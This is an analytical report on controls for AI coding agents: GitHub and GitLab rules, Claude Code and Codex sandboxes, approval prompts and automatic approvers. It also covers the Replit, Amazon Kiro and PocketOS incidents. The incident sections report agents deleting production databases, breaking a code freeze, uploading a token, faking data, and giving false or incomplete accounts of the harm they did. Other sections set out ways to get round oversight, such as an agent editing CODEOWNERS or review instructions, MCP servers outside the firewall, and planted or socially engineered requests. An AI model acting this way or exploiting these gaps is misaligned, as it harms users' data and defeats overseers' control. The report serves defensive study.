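GitHub loosened several of these controls in 2026. Since March, repository administrators have been able to let workflows run without the click. GitHub added this option because waiting for a person slowed the agent's work, but warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. In the login example, a malicious edit to `test.yml` would run as soon as the agent pushed it. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) announced that same month that repository administrators could also turn off individual scans, for example if one takes too long.

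GitHub made other controls available above the repository level. In April, it introduced a single firewall setting for all of an organisation's repositories (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). An organisation can now stop individual repositories from disabling the firewall, but by default the firewall is still turned on or off separately for each repository. In July, GitHub (2026) extended enterprise managed settings to the cloud agent. These let an enterprise decide which plugins its developers can use and whether they can skip approval prompts.

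The change with the most serious implications for review came in September, when GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number that a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). They can restrict this to certain file paths, so the company could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to `auth/`. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had enabled automatic Copilot reviews of pull requests by bots, including the cloud agent. GitHub's description of the approval feature does not exclude these pull requests. If Copilot's approval does count for them, a repository that requires one approval could accept code that one AI product wrote and another approved. The only person involved might be the developer who asked for the change and then merged it, which the rule against approving one's own pull request exists to prevent.

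Administrators can also exempt people, teams or apps from a ruleset. Until April 2026, the cloud agent could not sign its commits, so GitHub disabled it in any repository that required signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) offered the workaround of exempting the agent from the ruleset. An exemption covers every rule in the set, so the agent was also exempt from any tests that ruleset required. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent now signs its commits, so administrators who exempted it because it couldn't can remove the exemption.

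### Control files that the agent can edit

Rulesets are settings, but CODEOWNERS, workflow files and instruction files are ordinary repository files that the agent can propose changes to.

GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that would receive the change. If the agent edits the login code and also deletes the security team's line from CODEOWNERS, the security team still has to approve that pull request. But if the agent's pull request changes only CODEOWNERS, and nobody owns that file, any colleague's approval is enough to merge it. The next change to the login code then no longer needs the security team's approval. CODEOWNERS should therefore list an owner for itself.

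GitHub also recommends rulesets that require human review for changes to the agent's configuration, including instruction files such as AGENTS.md and the setup file, `copilot-setup-steps.yml`. The setup file deserves particular care because its commands prepare the agent's environment before the agent starts, and the firewall does not cover them.

Another weakness of instruction files is that an agent can change the instructions used to review its own work. Copilot code review reads instructions from the branch with the proposed changes rather than from main, which lets a team test new review instructions before merging them. But an agent could add a sentence to AGENTS.md telling reviewers to accept changes to login timeouts, and Copilot would read it while reviewing the same pull request. This does little harm as long as Copilot only comments, but once its approval counts, the added sentence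 could help get the change approved. Requiring a code owner's approval for changes to AGENTS.md would still stop the merge, provided the owner notices the sentence.

### Actions outside the pull request

Anderson also required the check to run every time. GitHub comes close to this for changes to a protected branch, though administrators can grant exemptions. But an agent can do harm during its session, before any merge.

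According to GitHub, the firewall applies to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not to setup steps or to MCP servers, which give the agent access to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall. It says the firewall works only inside the GitHub Actions environment, but users can now run sessions in a "cloud sandbox" instead. Taken literally, GitHub's description means that the firewall does not cover those sessions, although the sandbox may have its own network limits.

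MCP servers are the more serious gap. If a company connects one that can delete customer records, the agent can delete them mid-session without going through a branch rule or a reviewer. An enterprise can publish a list of approved servers, but according to GitHub's guidance on governing agents, the list matches servers only by name, people can bypass it, and it does not apply to the cloud agent. The cloud agent's MCP servers are configured in the repository's settings, so administrators have to control them there and limit what the servers' credentials allow.

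In June 2026, GitHub added automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. Each automation is limited to one repository (GitHub, *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Since August, a comment containing chosen text has also been able to trigger one (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, anyone with write access can create an automation in a private or internal repository. GitHub stores an automation's instructions outside the repository's files, so nobody reviews them in a pull request, even where a one-line code change might need two approvals. Repository administrators can see the sessions that another user's automations start, but not the automations themselves.

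The creator of an automation chooses which tools the agent may use but cannot approve the resulting pull requests. By default, an automation ignores events caused by people without write access, so a stranger cannot trigger it by opening an issue. According to GitHub, a repository setting can remove this last protection.

Like other code-hosting services, GitHub is too large to meet Anderson's size condition. A team can test its own rulesets, but because GitHub's code is not public, the team has to trust the service that enforces them. GitHub explains the purpose of each limit but gives no figures on how often the limits fail. Still, misleading text cannot change how the branch rules apply, though it can influence an AI reviewer.

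### Permissions for individual tools

GitLab, a competing hosting service, adds a control that applies before an agent uses a tool. Administrators can set each of an agent's tools to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny", according to GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026). They can therefore require a person's approval before a tool deletes records, which a merge rule cannot do. Koch reports that these policies also cover other companies' agents if they connect through GitLab's MCP server.

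GitLab also requires both the agent and the person who instructed it to have permission to access a resource, so a junior developer cannot use an agent with broader access to bypass their own limits. For code changes, GitLab has merge approval rules much like GitHub's. Its tool settings are coarser than a path rule, because permission to use a file-writing tool does not by itself distinguish the login code from the documentation. The "Always ask" setting also depends on the judgment of the person who answers.

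### Checking the agent's configuration before it runs

CODEOWNERS controls changes to an instruction file within one repository, but teams often copy these files from elsewhere. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Madatha adjusted for forks (copies of whole repositories) and found that 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories. Fewer than 1% of the files declared which tools or actions the agent was allowed to use, compared with 33% of Actions workflows. The figure of under 1% is uncertain because it is based on only 31 confirmed cases and an unreliable method of detecting them.

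Madatha proposes treating such files like software packages that need approval before installation. A tool called Rel(AI)Build computes a file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and installs the file only if the hash matches the approved version. It also rejects files that contain credentials or give an agent more tools than its role allows. For example, an agent with a read-only role cannot have a tool that runs commands. Madatha calls these decisions "deterministic", meaning that ordinary code makes all of them without a language model.

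A separate test measures how far the wording of an instruction file has drifted from a version that a person reviewed. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two versions, their similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

that is, the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either. The tool rates the risk as low if $J$ is at least 0.80. Adding one new word to a file with 100 distinct words gives $100/101$, or about 0.99. An attacker could add 25 new words and still get $100/125 = 0.80$. One added option that tells the agent to skip Git's checks would therefore pass as low risk, as Madatha acknowledges. The hash would detect the edit, but it cannot show whether the edit matters.

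Rel(AI)Build has other weaknesses on a developer's own machine. It stamps its record of installed files with a key stored there. Any program running under the developer's account, including a coding agent without a sandbox, can read that key and forge the stamp. Some harnesses also do little to enforce the permissions declared in a configuration file, so a correct file may have no effect. Madatha confirmed that the checks block planted violations but has not yet studied whether they help development teams.

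Koch's proposal, the Assurance Spine, concerns a later moment, when a team decides whether to merge or deploy. Each piece of evidence counts only for what its source is able to establish. If an item of evidence $e$ claims certain properties, and $\mathrm{Cap}$ is the set of properties that its source can vouch for, then the trusted properties are

$$\mathrm{TrustedProps}(e)=\mathrm{properties}(e)\cap \mathrm{Cap}(\mathrm{source}(e))$$

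A passing unit test can show that a function returned the expected result, but not that a person authorised the merge. Likewise, an AI review cannot show that someone organisationally independent checked the work. Under this rule, Copilot's approval could not replace an independent colleague's, although GitHub can count the two the same way.

Koch also ties evidence and approvals to an exact version of both the code and the policy, and freezes the policy during verification. GitHub's option to dismiss stale approvals covers only changes to the code. In the login example, freezing the policy would mean judging the pull request by the tests as they were before the agent edited `test.yml`. The frozen criteria have to be stored somewhere the agent cannot write. Koch's tests of the reference software on prepared scenarios show that it follows its own rules, but not that it makes real releases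 safer.

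## Sandboxes and permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex

GitHub's cloud agent works on GitHub's servers, but many developers run Claude Code or Codex on their own computers, which also hold their other projects and saved passwords. Branch rules don't apply until the agent pushes something. Before then, the harness can pause and request approval, or the operating system can restrict what the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic and OpenAI offer both controls and have published figures on how the controls perform.

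### One command through the layers

Suppose a developer at the subscription company is using Claude Code to work on the website, and the model issues a call to run `npm install`, which downloads the outside code packages the website depends on. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, so this routine command may execute code that neither the developer nor the model has read.

Claude Code compares the text of a command with its permission rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule requires approval, and an allow rule lets it run without approval. If several rules match, deny takes priority over ask, and ask over allow.

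These rules are predictable, but an allow rule for `npm install` also covers whatever the installation scripts do. Text matching can also block too much. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a filter with similar rules on 14 calls, and it handled 13 as intended. It should have asked before deleting a test folder, but it blocked the command because the text began like a command that erases the whole disk.

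The developer may also have set up a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call, which the hook can block. Because a hook is ordinary code, it can check things that a text rule cannot, such as whether the list of packages has changed since the last review. Koch found hooks in several other products, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

A hook runs with the developer's full access, so a hook from a stranger's repository is dangerous. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders found three flaws that let a project's files trigger code before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, that code was a hook. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer to agree before processing the project's settings.

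If the rules and hooks don't decide whether a command can run, it needs approval from the developer in manual mode or from a second model in auto mode. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default skips this step for most commands because the operating system will confine them.

Finally, the command starts inside the sandbox. It can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and any scripts it starts have the same limits. Its network connections have to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed hosts. GitHub's firewall for its cloud agent uses a similar list. Claude Code's list is empty at first, so someone has to approve the first connection to the package registry. If an installation script then tries to send a file to an unfamiliar host, someone has to approve that connection too.

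The earlier layers determine whether a command can run, mostly from its text. The sandbox restricts what the command can do while it runs, so, according to Anthropic, it "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

### What the operating system enforces

On macOS and Linux, both companies rely on existing security tools. Seatbelt is a macOS framework that limits what a process can reach. Bubblewrap, an open-source Linux tool, starts a process with a restricted view of the computer's files and network. Seccomp, a feature of the Linux kernel, filters the system calls a process can make.

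OpenAI built its own sandbox for Windows because it found no suitable existing one. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, but rejected it because Codex needs direct access to the developer's tools and files. The first version ran Codex's commands under a special identity that Windows file permissions allowed to write only in chosen folders.

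The table compares the two products on a developer's own machine, based on documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux, and Linux running inside Windows (WSL2) | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows itself | No sandbox | OpenAI's own sandbox |
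| Where commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
| The project's Git data | Writable, except hooks and configuration | Read-only |
| Network | Approved hosts only | Off |

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost any file on the computer, including those with passwords and keys. The sandbox's network restrictions make it harder to send those secrets elsewhere, so turning off either the file or the network restrictions weakens the other.

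If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code fails open by default and runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead, and can require the sandbox for every developer in the company.

Some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox, so Claude Code may retry a failed command outside it. In manual mode, the developer has to approve the retry unless an allow rule matches the command. An allow rule that a developer wrote to avoid approving `npm install` each time therefore also lets that command run outside the sandbox on a retry. A strict setting turns these retries off.

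Anthropic contrasts this with the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which ran entirely inside a virtual machine. No program outside it could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a tired user or a persuasive hidden instruction can make the harness run a command without the sandbox.

Anthropic also reports that the established isolation software in its products has held up, while a proxy it wrote itself failed. The proxy correctly limited Cowork to approved hosts, including Anthropic's own service. An outsider showed that a malicious file could get Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy now also checks whose account a request uses. Approving a host lets the agent use everything that host offers, which may be much more than the developer intended.

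### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts, but that figure alone does not show whether they review requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. A careful developer might refuse 70, including all ten dangerous ones. A developer who refuses 70 at random would also approve 93%, but would let through about nine of the ten dangerous requests.

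Anthropic believes that many users gradually adopt the second pattern. It noticed approval fatigue within weeks of Claude Code's launch and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Experienced users let actions run without approval about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes wrong. Interrupting works if the user notices the problem in time, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes a few seconds.

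*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. A person doing the same job would have read about 100 permission prompts for each action the automatic reviewer refused.

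Frequent prompts also lead people to remove protection, much as machine operators bypass guards that slow them down. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch Codex to full access or write very broad allow rules. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Because a Python script can do whatever the user can, this rule permits almost anything.

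Sandboxing reduces the number of permission prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic measured an 84% reduction with Claude Code's sandbox. But nobody reviews the agent's actions inside the sandbox before they happen. The sandbox mainly protects the rest of the computer. The agent must be able to edit the project, so a sandboxed command can normally delete the project's files too.

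### Automatic approvers

Both companies now offer a model that answers approval requests in the user's place. Anthropic designed its version partly around incidents involving its own staff's agents, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Agents had deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

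Claude Code's auto mode allows some actions without a check, including reading files and editing files in the project. A classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, checks most of the others in two stages. The first stage makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier, and instructions in a malicious web page cannot reach it directly.

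When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

Codex's Auto-review examines only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. It considers the user's intent, the company's policy and the likely damage. If the reviewer crashes, times out or gives an unreadable answer, the action does not run.

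The table shows how often each approver made the wrong decision in its company's own tests. The figures for Auto-review come from Trębacz and colleagues.

| Approver | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| | 52 real overeager actions | Allowed 17% |
| | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |
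| Codex Auto-review | Real requests by Codex that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| | Invented overeager actions | Allowed 9.7% |
| | Invented attacks through hidden instructions | Allowed 0.7% |

The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from real behaviour, but it is imprecise. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should see, so the approver may do worse on new cases. The test includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harmful actions that nobody noticed.

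The two companies used different cases, so OpenAI's lower figure for overeager actions does not show that its reviewer is better. The 0.7% covers only certain attacks. Across all the attack categories, which include deleting or tampering with data, the reviewer allowed 9.8%, although the researchers considered many of these cases too minor to block. The 0.9% of refusals may not all be errors, since some of the requests that users had approved may have deserved a refusal.

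In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefit outweighed the other errors it caused.

An approver that relies on the user's wishes also fails if someone deceives the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a malicious request into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside address. The request came from the user, so a classifier had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the leak.

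Blocking around 83% of overeager actions is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise skip all approvals. Anthropic warns that a user who reads every request carefully may lose protection by switching to auto mode. OpenAI says that Auto-review offers no guarantee and that testers misled it into approving commands.

### Actions that continue during a pause

An approval request protects the user only if the action waits for the answer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six open-source frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. They included LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, but not Claude Code or Codex. Khan examined four expectations that a user might reasonably have:

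- While the agent waits for approval, no action that the approval should hold back goes ahead.
- A rejected action never happens.
- When the agent resumes after a pause, it does not repeat an action it has already taken.
- After the user cancels a run or it reaches its time limit, no further action takes effect.

None of the six frameworks met all the expectations that applied to it. Five could ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead while the agent was supposedly paused, so a rejection might come too late. Khan used small test programs without a language model, so the fault was in the frameworks' own code and not in a model's decisions.

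Khan then ran the frameworks with real models, and an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). This happened every time a model issued the relevant actions together. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear, so these results do not measure how often approvals fail in everyday use. But an attacker who can influence the model's plan could trigger the fault reliably.

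Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that holds each action until the decision arrives. It blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. SoundGate works only if every action passes through it, which is the first of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor.

### What users give up when they turn prompts off

A developer can turn off Codex's permission prompts and keep its sandbox. Codex then works within the same limits on files and network access, and actions that would have needed approval do not run. The "full access" setting removes both the prompts and the sandbox. OpenAI does not allow that setting internally, according to its description of how it runs Codex.

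In Claude Code, the prompts and the sandbox are harder to separate because some of the sandbox's limits depend on someone answering the prompts. If a developer turns off all permission prompts but leaves the sandbox on, connections to unfamiliar hosts go through without approval, unless a stricter network setting is also on. A command that fails inside the sandbox can also run again outside it without approval.

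OpenAI investigated several reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), reported that the deletions most often happened with full access on and no sandbox or Auto-review. He said the model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting for the user's home folder location, then deleted the home folder by mistake. Codex's normal sandbox would have blocked a deletion outside the project and temporary folders. A permission prompt might not have helped, because the command could have looked like routine cleanup.

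### The loss of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, gives these figures and presents the event as the developer's claim.

The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One task was to rebuild a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere. To remove a junction safely, a program should delete only the pointer. The agent's cleanup script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

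The script also damaged the project's Git data, so the developer could not recover the file history. According to SC Media UK, other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

SC Media UK did not report which permission mode the developer had chosen or whether anyone approved the script. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has no sandbox of its own when it runs directly on Windows. Unless the developer had set up a container, a virtual machine or WSL2, no sandbox limited the script, and the only controls were permission rules, hooks and approval.

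Approval would have been a weak safeguard here. A person or model reviewing the command would probably have seen a script for cleaning up a test environment, which was the task. To foresee the damage, the reviewer would have had to read the script, know that some of the folders were junctions, and notice that the script did not check for them.

Claude Code's sandbox might not have saved the files either, because they belonged to the project the agent was working on, and the sandbox normally allows changes to the project folder. The sandbox would have helped if the junctions led outside the folder where the agent could write, because the operating system checks a file's real location. Codex's default sandbox would have kept the Git data read-only, so the developer could have restored any files saved in the history.

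OpenAI recommends letting Codex edit files without approval only in folders under version control, where a developer can usually undo a bad change. But Git history stored on the same disk doesn't serve as a backup if the agent can delete it too.

### Terok: holding changes in a separate copy

Vyskočil and colleagues designed Terok for developers who want an agent to work for long periods without interruption. They accept that a person who checks every command could prevent harm, but they expect most developers to eventually give in and allow everything. Terok therefore lets the agent run any command inside a container and controls what enters and leaves it.

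Before the agent starts, Terok copies the project's main repository to a gateway repository on the developer's machine. The agent can commit, merge and push to the gateway as if it were the main repository. The code stays on the developer's machine until the developer has inspected it and decided which changes to forward. A pull request also holds changes for review, but the agent has to first push its branch to the hosting service, where automatic tests may run its code.

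If a cleanup script in the container destroyed everything it could reach, the main repository would survive, and the developer would lose only work not yet forwarded. For the options project, this setup would have preserved the code and its history. Data files stored outside the repository would still need a separate backup.

A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the developer has allowed the destination. Terok offers a prepared list of allowed hosts and shows a desktop notification when the agent tries another. These notifications are also permission prompts, and a developer who receives many may stop reading them. They cover only network destinations, though, not every command.

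Terok depends on the container, the operating system and the developer's computer being secure. An agent that broke out of the container would escape its limits. For stronger isolation, developers can run the agent in a small virtual machine, but Vyskočil and colleagues still describe this option as experimental. They explain how the safeguards should work but report no tests of how well the safeguards perform.

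The design also depends on the person who forwards the changes to catch malicious code, which Vyskočil and colleagues admit may be hard to spot, especially if the agent tries to hide it. The developer has to review a large finished change instead of judging hundreds of commands.

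## Three production failures: Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

Terok keeps an agent's changes in a separate copy until a developer forwards them. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents instead had credentials for live systems, so a mistaken deletion took effect immediately. Most information about these incidents comes from the people and companies involved, who disagree about some of the causes.

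### Replit: one database for development and production

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an agent, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an application that stored records on executives and companies. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the production database. It is unclear which request the agent was working on at the time.

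Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. He also said he had told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something. That remark may not refer to the deletion, because in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) it follows a complaint that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 people.

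The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent had direct access to live data. SaaStr calls the mixing of development and production data the biggest issue. Development teams usually keep test data in a separate database, which an agent can destroy without affecting customers. Lemkin's project had no separate database, and he found no way to make Replit enforce a freeze. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again within seconds after he complained about this in a post on 20 July.

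The deleted database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier state, could not help. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to The Stack, Masad said the company spent the weekend starting to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Fortune also reported a better rollback system and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the published application uses the production database and the editor uses the development one.

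With this separation, a mistaken command during development should no longer reach customers' data. But the agent's code still runs in production once the user publishes it, so a faulty routine could still delete records there. The separation gives the user a chance to find the fault before publishing, by running the code on disposable data.

### Amazon: a role with too many permissions

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was unavailable for 13 hours.

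Neither this account nor Amazon's reply mentions a written rule against deletion, so the incident, unlike the Replit case, is not evidence that an agent ignored an instruction. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise. An AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them. It also reported that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval for this change, although AWS normally required it for such changes. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer in this case had "broader permissions than expected".

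Amazon published a reply with a different explanation, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases continued to work, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length or describe how engineers restored the service.

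Amazon now requires peer review for production access and has introduced staff training. The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only after the failure is hard to reconcile with blaming user error. But a company that had found a faulty access control would also tighten access, so the changes are consistent with either explanation.

The two accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved, but calls its involvement a coincidence. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. According to the Financial Times's sources, the agent chose a drastic solution that an engineer might not have chosen. The outage required both that choice and the permission to carry it out, so a correctly configured role would have prevented it under either account. Peer review adds a second chance to stop a bad change, although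 reviewers also miss some bad changes.

Other parts of the dispute remain unresolved. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The dispute continued in March 2026 over separate failures of Amazon's shopping website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

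### PocketOS: a token for web addresses that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was built into Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, it ran into a credential mismatch and responded by deleting a storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's hosting provider (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

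The agent was subject to two sets of written rules, Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's published wording and the project's rules. Read literally, this rule covers Git commands, not the deletion of a database volume. A sensible reader would have applied it to the deletion as well, since that was even more destructive, but the agent did not.

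The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

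Crane and Abdelwahab partly mean different kinds of scope. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented this deletion. But Crane also wanted tokens limited to certain operations, such as managing domains, and none of the three token types Abdelwahab lists has such a limit. If PocketOS had needed to manage the domains of its live service, even the narrowest of these tokens might have been able to delete that service's database.

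If the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent a request directly to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the volume immediately without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evals (tests of how AI systems behave) for it. Such tests may show that an agent usually avoids an action, but the API would still carry out the action if the agent requested it.

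The deletion also left PocketOS without access to the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane says Railway stores these backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation as warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion, in a post that Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces.

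Even if Abdelwahab is right about the backups, PocketOS could not restore its own data without Railway's help. Backups need to be independent of the data they protect, so that one mistake cannot remove both. A copy in a separate account, with its credential stored where the agent couldn't find it, would have been independent in this way and would probably have shortened the disruption.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that the API now also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of the backups too. If this rule had been in force in April, PocketOS could have undone the deletion on its own. But the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and it doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites the data instead of deleting the volume, so a separate backup is still necessary.

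### What an agent's confession can show

Both Replit's agent and PocketOS's agent wrote apologetic explanations, which news coverage quoted widely. Some common claims about the two incidents rest only on these texts:

- Replit's agent said that it "panicked" when database queries returned nothing.
- PocketOS's agent said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had wanted to fix the credential mismatch.

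Other evidence supports the deletions themselves. Masad confirmed the first, and Crane and Railway published the same request for the second.

When a model is asked to explain an earlier action, it writes new text based on the session so far and the question. If the user is angry and the session contains a list of safety rules, the model is likely to confess to breaking those rules one by one, whatever led to the action. The confession is therefore weak evidence of the cause, though Crane treats it as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the rollback would work, which Lemkin could check.

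*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents in a simulated setting and compared what agents wrote with what they had done. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm. The same happened in 18 of 49 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers therefore used a program to inspect the files and databases afterwards instead of relying on the agents' accounts.

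### Rebuilding the Replit and Kiro incidents

Wang and colleagues built two versions of the Replit incident that differed only in the suspected cause. In both, the agent's instructions included a code freeze, and a user reported that the search for executives was broken. In the first, the project's tests used the production database and rebuilt the table of executives on every run, so an agent that ran the tests wiped 1,206 records. In the second, the tests used a temporary database.

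Five current models worked on both versions. They wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The freeze was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the database setup. This is evidence that separating the databases was an effective fix.

Replit's agent could plausibly have deleted the data by running tests, since Lemkin complained that Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database. But the experiment does not show that this happened, because Wang and colleagues had to fill in details that the public reports left out.

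They also ran the shared-database version in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, three times each. Both products asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted anything. The written instruction seems to have prevented harm, but there were only six runs, and none without the freeze for comparison.

The researchers could not reproduce the Kiro deletion. In one version, GPT-5.6-luna left the environment intact in all 30 repeated runs. In a second version, set in cloud operations, no model caused harm. These results don't refute the Financial Times's account, because public reports include little about what Kiro had seen or what the engineers had told it before it acted.

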